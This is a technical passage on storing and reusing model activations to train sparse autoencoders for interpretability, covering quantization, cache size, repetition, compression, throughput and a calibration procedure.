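JumpReLU SAEs have an extra problem because the optimizer must also learn a threshold for every latent. chanind-goodfire trained three with the same data and sparsity penalty, aiming for 100 active latents per token (L0). The full-precision SAE ended with an L0 of 17.3, compared with 69.8 for the one with int8 optimizer state and 86.3 for the one with int8 state and stochastic rounding. The difference was not visible in the training loss.

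The low-precision SAEs ended closer to the target only by accident. The penalty should have kept raising the thresholds, but rounding erased most of those updates, and the lower thresholds let more latents activate. The thresholds moved by 1.04 times the learning rate per step with full-precision state and by 0.078 times with int8 state, about 13 times less.

Keeping only the thresholds' optimizer state in full precision largely fixed the problem. In a shorter run, L0 was 19.6 in full precision, 331 with int8 state throughout, and 27.1 with int8 state for everything except the thresholds. These results come from one seed. Stochastic rounding, which repaired most of the damage at sequence starts, did not prevent the problem here.

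L0 also roughly doubled in Yeung's JumpReLU SAEs when he trained them on naive int4 activations. He used the same training arithmetic for every storage format, so rounded optimizer state can't have caused the increase. An unexpected L0 is therefore a sign of a problem, but not of whether the problem is in the stored data or the optimizer.

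## How can a training set of activations be made smaller safely?

The size of an activation cache is the number of vectors times the bytes per vector, so a researcher can shrink it by reducing either. Going from 16 to 4 bits per value cuts the size by a factor of four. Storing fewer vectors and training on each one several times can cut it by more. In experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, reconstruction stopped improving once the cache reached between 1/64 and 1/4 of the training budget. A researcher can also keep no cache and run the language model during training, but then has to repeat that computation for every new SAE.

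### Training repeatedly on a smaller cache

Koriagin and colleagues trained 96 BatchTopK SAEs with $k = 32$ on residual-stream activations from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, covering four dictionary sizes and three budgets. Within each comparison, they fixed the number of token-visits and varied the number of distinct activations, from a single pass over entirely new activations to 128 passes over a cache 128 times smaller. They measured explained variance on a million held-out tokens.

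Very small caches clearly harmed training. With 32,000 latents and 128 million token-visits, explained variance was 0.587 for a cache of 1 million activations and 0.661 when every activation was new. An SAE can't learn a concept that is missing from the cache, however often the activations are repeated. If a concept appears at a fraction $p$ of tokens, a cache of $U$ independent tokens misses it with probability $(1-p)^U$. For a concept that appears once in 10 million tokens, the probability is 14% for a cache of 20 million tokens and 0.03% for one of 80 million. Neighbouring tokens are related, so real caches miss rare concepts more often than this formula predicts.

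Larger caches soon stopped helping. This table gives the smallest cache tested that came within 0.005 of the best explained variance, with the saving in brackets:

| Latents | 128 million token-visits | 640 million | 1.28 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 8 million (16×) | 20 million (32×) | 20 million (64×) |
| 32,000 | 16 million (8×) | 40 million (16×) | 40 million (32×) |
| 64,000 | 16 million (8×) | 80 million (8×) | 80 million (16×) |
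| 128,000 | 16 million (8×) | 80 million (8×) | 160 million (8×) |

At the largest training budget, doubling the dictionary size doubled the disk cache needed. But for the three smaller dictionaries, doubling the budget from 640 million to 1.28 billion didn't increase the cache needed.

Each entry comes from single training runs, and the tested sizes mostly double from one to the next, so Koriagin and colleagues give a range that extends to the next size up. Choosing that larger size reduces the savings to between 4 and 32 times. At 640 million token-visits, halving the tolerance to 0.0025 doubled the required cache for three of the four dictionaries.

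The plateau also appeared at layers 5 and 25 and in three Qwen3 models. With 32,000 latents and 640 million token-visits, 40 million activations were enough for TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs. The same number was enough for Python code, but mathematical text needed 80 million.

### How much is a repeated activation worth?

To describe the plateau, Koriagin and colleagues adapted a formula from research on training language models with limited text. If training makes $N$ token-visits to $U$ distinct activations, the number of repeats is $R = N/U - 1$. They assume that the value of each further pass declines exponentially, at a rate set by a constant $R^*$. Adding up the passes gives an effective number of activations:

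$$N_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right].$$

When $R$ is much smaller than $R^*$, repeated activations are worth nearly as much as new ones. When $R$ is much larger, $N_{\text{eff}}$ approaches its limit of $U(1 + R^*)$.

The fitted $R^*$ is $103.3\,D^{-0.526}$, where $D$ is the number of latents in thousands. It is about 17 for 32,000 latents and 8 for 128,000, so larger dictionaries gain less from repetition. With $N_{\text{eff}}$ in millions, the fitted explained variance is

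$$\text{EV} = 0.760 - 0.328\,D^{-0.486} - 0.440\,N_{\text{eff}}^{-0.477}.$$

For 32,000 latents and 1.28 billion token-visits, the formulas give:

| Distinct activations | Passes | Effective number | Fitted explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 billion | 1 | 1.28 billion | 0.685 |
| 40 million | 32 | about 600 million | 0.678 |
| 10 million | 128 | about 180 million | 0.662 |

The cache of 40 million is worth less than half as much as entirely new data, but at that point more data adds so little that explained variance falls by less than 0.01.

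A version fitted only to the smallest and largest budgets predicted the middle one with a typical error of 0.003. It was less accurate for the largest dictionary when that dictionary was undertrained. The constants come from one layer of one model at one sparsity, so a few pilot runs are a safer guide for a new model.

### Does repetition preserve the latents?

Koriagin and colleagues also tested 24 of the SAEs on SAEBench, a standard set of tests. Classifying text with a few latents worked about equally well at every cache size. Scores for automatically written descriptions of latents changed only modestly, but bringing them close to their best took two to four times as many distinct activations as it did for reconstruction.

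The results for feature absorption were mixed. Absorption occurs when a general latent, such as one for words that start with "s", does not activate on "snake" because a more specific latent for that word is active. With 32,000 and 64,000 latents, absorption became worse as the cache grew. Ghosh and colleagues likewise found that SAEs trained on less data often had less absorption than their 500-million-token references. More varied data might produce more specific latents, which then activate in place of general ones, but neither study tested this explanation.

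These tests don't show whether the same latents appear. Ghosh and colleagues compared the latents of ReLU SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with a reference, and the share with a strict match rose from 28% at 5 million tokens to 47% at 50 million. But those SAEs used each activation only once, so the result doesn't show how repeating activations would have affected the share.

Yeung tested repetition on GPT-2 small, with the usual TopK SAEs at layer 6. Some SAEs made about five passes over 20 million tokens, and others read 98.5 million tokens once. Pairs with the same seed agreed on 84% to 86% of live latents. Part of this agreement comes from the first fifth of training, when both SAEs saw identical batches and changes seem to matter most. But when the seeds differed, repeated-text SAEs still agreed with fresh-text SAEs almost as often as fresh-text SAEs agreed with one another (32.8% against 33.4%).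 At this scale, repetition changed the dictionary much less than a new seed did.

A smaller cache should be a random sample of the full data. Ghosh and colleagues compared random sampling with a method that picks activations as far apart as possible. The second method favoured long vectors, raising the average length by 29% in the 5-million-token sample for Gemma. It improved the scores for automatic descriptions in 79% of comparisons but worsened reconstruction.

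### More text or more precision?

Four-bit storage can also fit more text into the same space. In Yeung's equal-bytes test on GPT-2, a cache of about 31 gigabytes held 20 million tokens in fp16, and another of the same size held 79 million in standardized int4. He trained SAEs on each cache for 98 million token-visits. He then compared them with fp32 SAEs that used fresh text and different seeds, so that shared weights or token order couldn't favour either cache.

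Both reached 32.6% agreement and their FVU differed by only 0.46%, so the extra text brought no measurable improvement. The test could detect serious damage, since naive int4 on 20 million tokens reached only 15.9% agreement.

Koriagin and colleagues' results suggest why, since 8 million distinct activations were enough at a similar budget for their smallest dictionary, which is somewhat larger than Yeung's. If GPT-2 behaves like Llama, the fp16 cache already held enough text. Four-bit storage should help more when the disk can't hold enough activations in 16 bits, for example when it fits only 5 million tokens in fp16 but 20 million in int4.

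### Lossless compression

A lossless compressor such as zstd gives common patterns shorter codes, and the original bytes can be recovered exactly. Yeung applied it to one piece of each GPT-2 cache:

| Storage format | Bytes per token | After zstd |
|---|---|---|
| fp16 | 1,536 | 1,419 |
| int8, standardized and rotated | 772 | 709 |
| naive int8 | 772 | 511 |
| int6, standardized and rotated | 580 | 557 |
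| naive int6 | 580 | 432 |
| int4, with 16 channels in fp16 | 412 | 309 |
| int4, standardized and rotated | 388 | 308 |
| standardized int4 | 388 | 304 |
| naive int4 | 388 | 146 |

Compression shrinks the naive formats most, which changes which formats give the best agreement for their size on GPT-2. Naive int8 ties with standardized and rotated int6 in agreement and is smaller after compression. Standardizing is still worthwhile at 4 bits, where standardized int4 ties with naive int6 and takes 30% less space.

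Compression takes time, mostly when the cache is written. *CLT-Forge* therefore offers both zstd and LZ4, a faster compressor that saves less space. Zstd often makes sense for a cache that will be read many times.

### Does a smaller cache train faster?

Yeung timed full training runs on an Nvidia A100, using the basic GPT-2 budget of 33 million token-visits. The fastest standardized int4 run was 1.09 times as fast as the fastest fp32 run when reading from a local disk, and 1.04 times as fast when reading from network storage. Both were below 1.10, the minimum he had set beforehand for a material gain.

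Training speed depended more on where the data was decoded than on its format. Decoding on the CPU was slow enough to make training 1.26 to 1.50 times slower with standardized int4 than with fp32. Moving the decoding and shuffling to the GPU removed this slowdown.

Training at full speed required reading about 367 megabytes per second from storage with fp32 activations and about 48 with standardized int4. The network storage delivered between 60 and 840 megabytes per second, so a compressed cache can protect a run when storage is slow. The benefit could be larger for bigger models. Lieberum and colleagues needed more than 1 GiB per second to train one SAE on fp32 activations from Gemma 2 9B, and int4 would reduce that to about an eighth.

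### Combining both savings on Llama

An activation from Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 channels and takes 8,192 bytes in 16 bits. For an SAE with 32,000 latents and 1.28 billion token-visits, the options are:

| Cache | 16 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1.28 billion activations | 10.5 TB | 2.6 TB |
| 80 million | 0.66 TB | 0.16 TB |
| 40 million | 0.33 TB | 0.08 TB |

Storing fewer activations with fewer bits each would make the cache 64 to 128 times smaller. This may be unnecessary for a single site, since 0.33 terabytes fits on an ordinary drive. For all 32 layers, it would reduce storage from 10.5 terabytes to 2.6.

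No one has tested the combination at this scale. Yeung's longest GPT-2 runs made about 16 passes over 4-bit data without obvious harm, but training on Llama's activations would need up to 32 passes, with the same rounding errors each time and a larger dictionary. The tokens with Llama's massive activations would also have to be stored separately.

### When generating activations is cheaper

Llama Scope trained its SAEs without a saved cache of activations. It ran the language model to fill a buffer in memory, then trained the SAEs on the buffer's contents in random order. Whenever the SAEs had used half of the buffer, it refilled the buffer and shuffled everything again.

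Generating activations during training often takes less work than caching them if a single SAE reads each activation once. The model has to process the text either way, and a cache adds the work of writing and reading. Generation suits projects that need many layers but only one SAE for each, because one run of the model produces activations at every layer, while a cache has to store each layer separately. Koriagin and colleagues also recommend it when the kind of text changes during training.

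Caching activations is more worthwhile the more often they are reused. EleutherAI's *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders* is a library that computes activations during training, so it needs no disk space for them, but its guide warns that trying different settings is slower than with a cache. SAELens recommends caching for such experiments.

Repeated passes can justify a cache even for one SAE. Let $C_{\text{gen}}$ be the cost of generating an activation and $C_{\text{SAE}}$ the cost of training on it once. Koriagin and colleagues give the ratio of the cost without a cache to the cost with one as

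$$\frac{N(C_{\text{gen}} + C_{\text{SAE}})}{U C_{\text{gen}} + N C_{\text{SAE}}}.$$

OpenMOSS estimated that training a sparse autoencoder on Pythia-160M takes six hours if the model runs during training and half an hour if the activations are read from a file, so generating the activations takes about 5.5 hours. With 16 passes over a cache one sixteenth the size, generation would take 0.34 hours and training 0.5, making the whole process about seven times faster. This estimate excludes the time to write the cache, and Koriagin and colleagues did not measure total running time.

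Regenerating activations can take a great deal of compute for very large models. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting activations for 3 billion tokens from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. The activations took up about 33 terabytes after compression. Regenerating them at 14,000 tokens per second on eight GPUs would take nearly 480 GPU-hours for every new SAE.

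### Calibrating a storage format

The seed floor depends on the model, layer, sparsity and training budget, so published multiples can't replace a local test. Yeung's procedure works for any change to an SAE's training data:

1. Run the model once and save a master copy of the activations. Make every compressed version from this copy, and let the seed alone determine the token order.
2. Train a reference SAE on the master copy, then train it again with the same seed and the same bytes. Agreement should be 100%. If the software isn't exactly repeatable, the measured figure becomes the ceiling.
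3. Train two more SAEs on the master copy with new seeds. The average agreement between the three seeds is the seed floor.
4. Change one value in a million by the smallest step fp32 allows and retrain with the original seed. The result is a reference point for how much agreement almost any change would cost.
5. Compare a cache with itself, which should give a correlation of exactly 1, and then with a copy shifted by one token, which should give a much lower one. The comparison with itself catches random errors in decoding, and the shifted copy catches a program that reports high agreement whatever its input. Repeat both checks after every change to the code.
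6. Train on each compressed version with the original seed. Divide its agreement by the seed floor, and report seed-stable latents separately, using at least two definitions of stability.

The calibration takes four training runs, not counting the reference SAE, and two evaluation passes, regardless of how many formats are compared. On Yeung's laptop, four runs at the basic GPT-2 budget would take under four hours. Four runs for an SAE trained on billions of tokens would be a major expense. Shorter runs can still reveal a format as bad as naive int4, but they make good formats look better, relative to a new seed, than they are.

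Relative L2 error can narrow the list of formats before retraining, because it ranked them almost as well as retraining did. If there is compute for one more run, that run should use the chosen format with a new seed, which removes the advantage of shared starting weights.

### Choosing what to store

If the model runs in bf16, the cache should use bf16 too, since this loses nothing and takes half the space of fp32. 4-bit storage is then four times smaller than the cache it replaces, rather than eight times smaller as it would be with fp32. For activations computed in fp32, fp16 preserves more latents than bf16, as long as no value exceeds its range.

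If activations stored at 16 bits take too much space and the goal is good reconstruction, reducing the number of distinct activations is usually a better first step than rounding them further. It can save more space, and the evidence for it comes from larger models and budgets. It is less well tested for studies that depend on particular latents, so those studies should include a check of how many latents reappear.

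Four-bit storage needs standardized channels. Yeung recommends leaving out the rotation. The evidence that 4 bits are enough covers only TopK SAEs.

Reducing the number of channels is much riskier. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes a cache for an image generator in which a fixed matrix projects each vector to 1,024 channels. On GPT-2, PCA and random projection both changed the learned dictionary more than a new seed did, so a dictionary trained on such a cache may not resemble one trained on the full vectors.

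A cache meant only for an existing SAE needs none of this calibration. The frozen-dictionary test on a small sample is enough.
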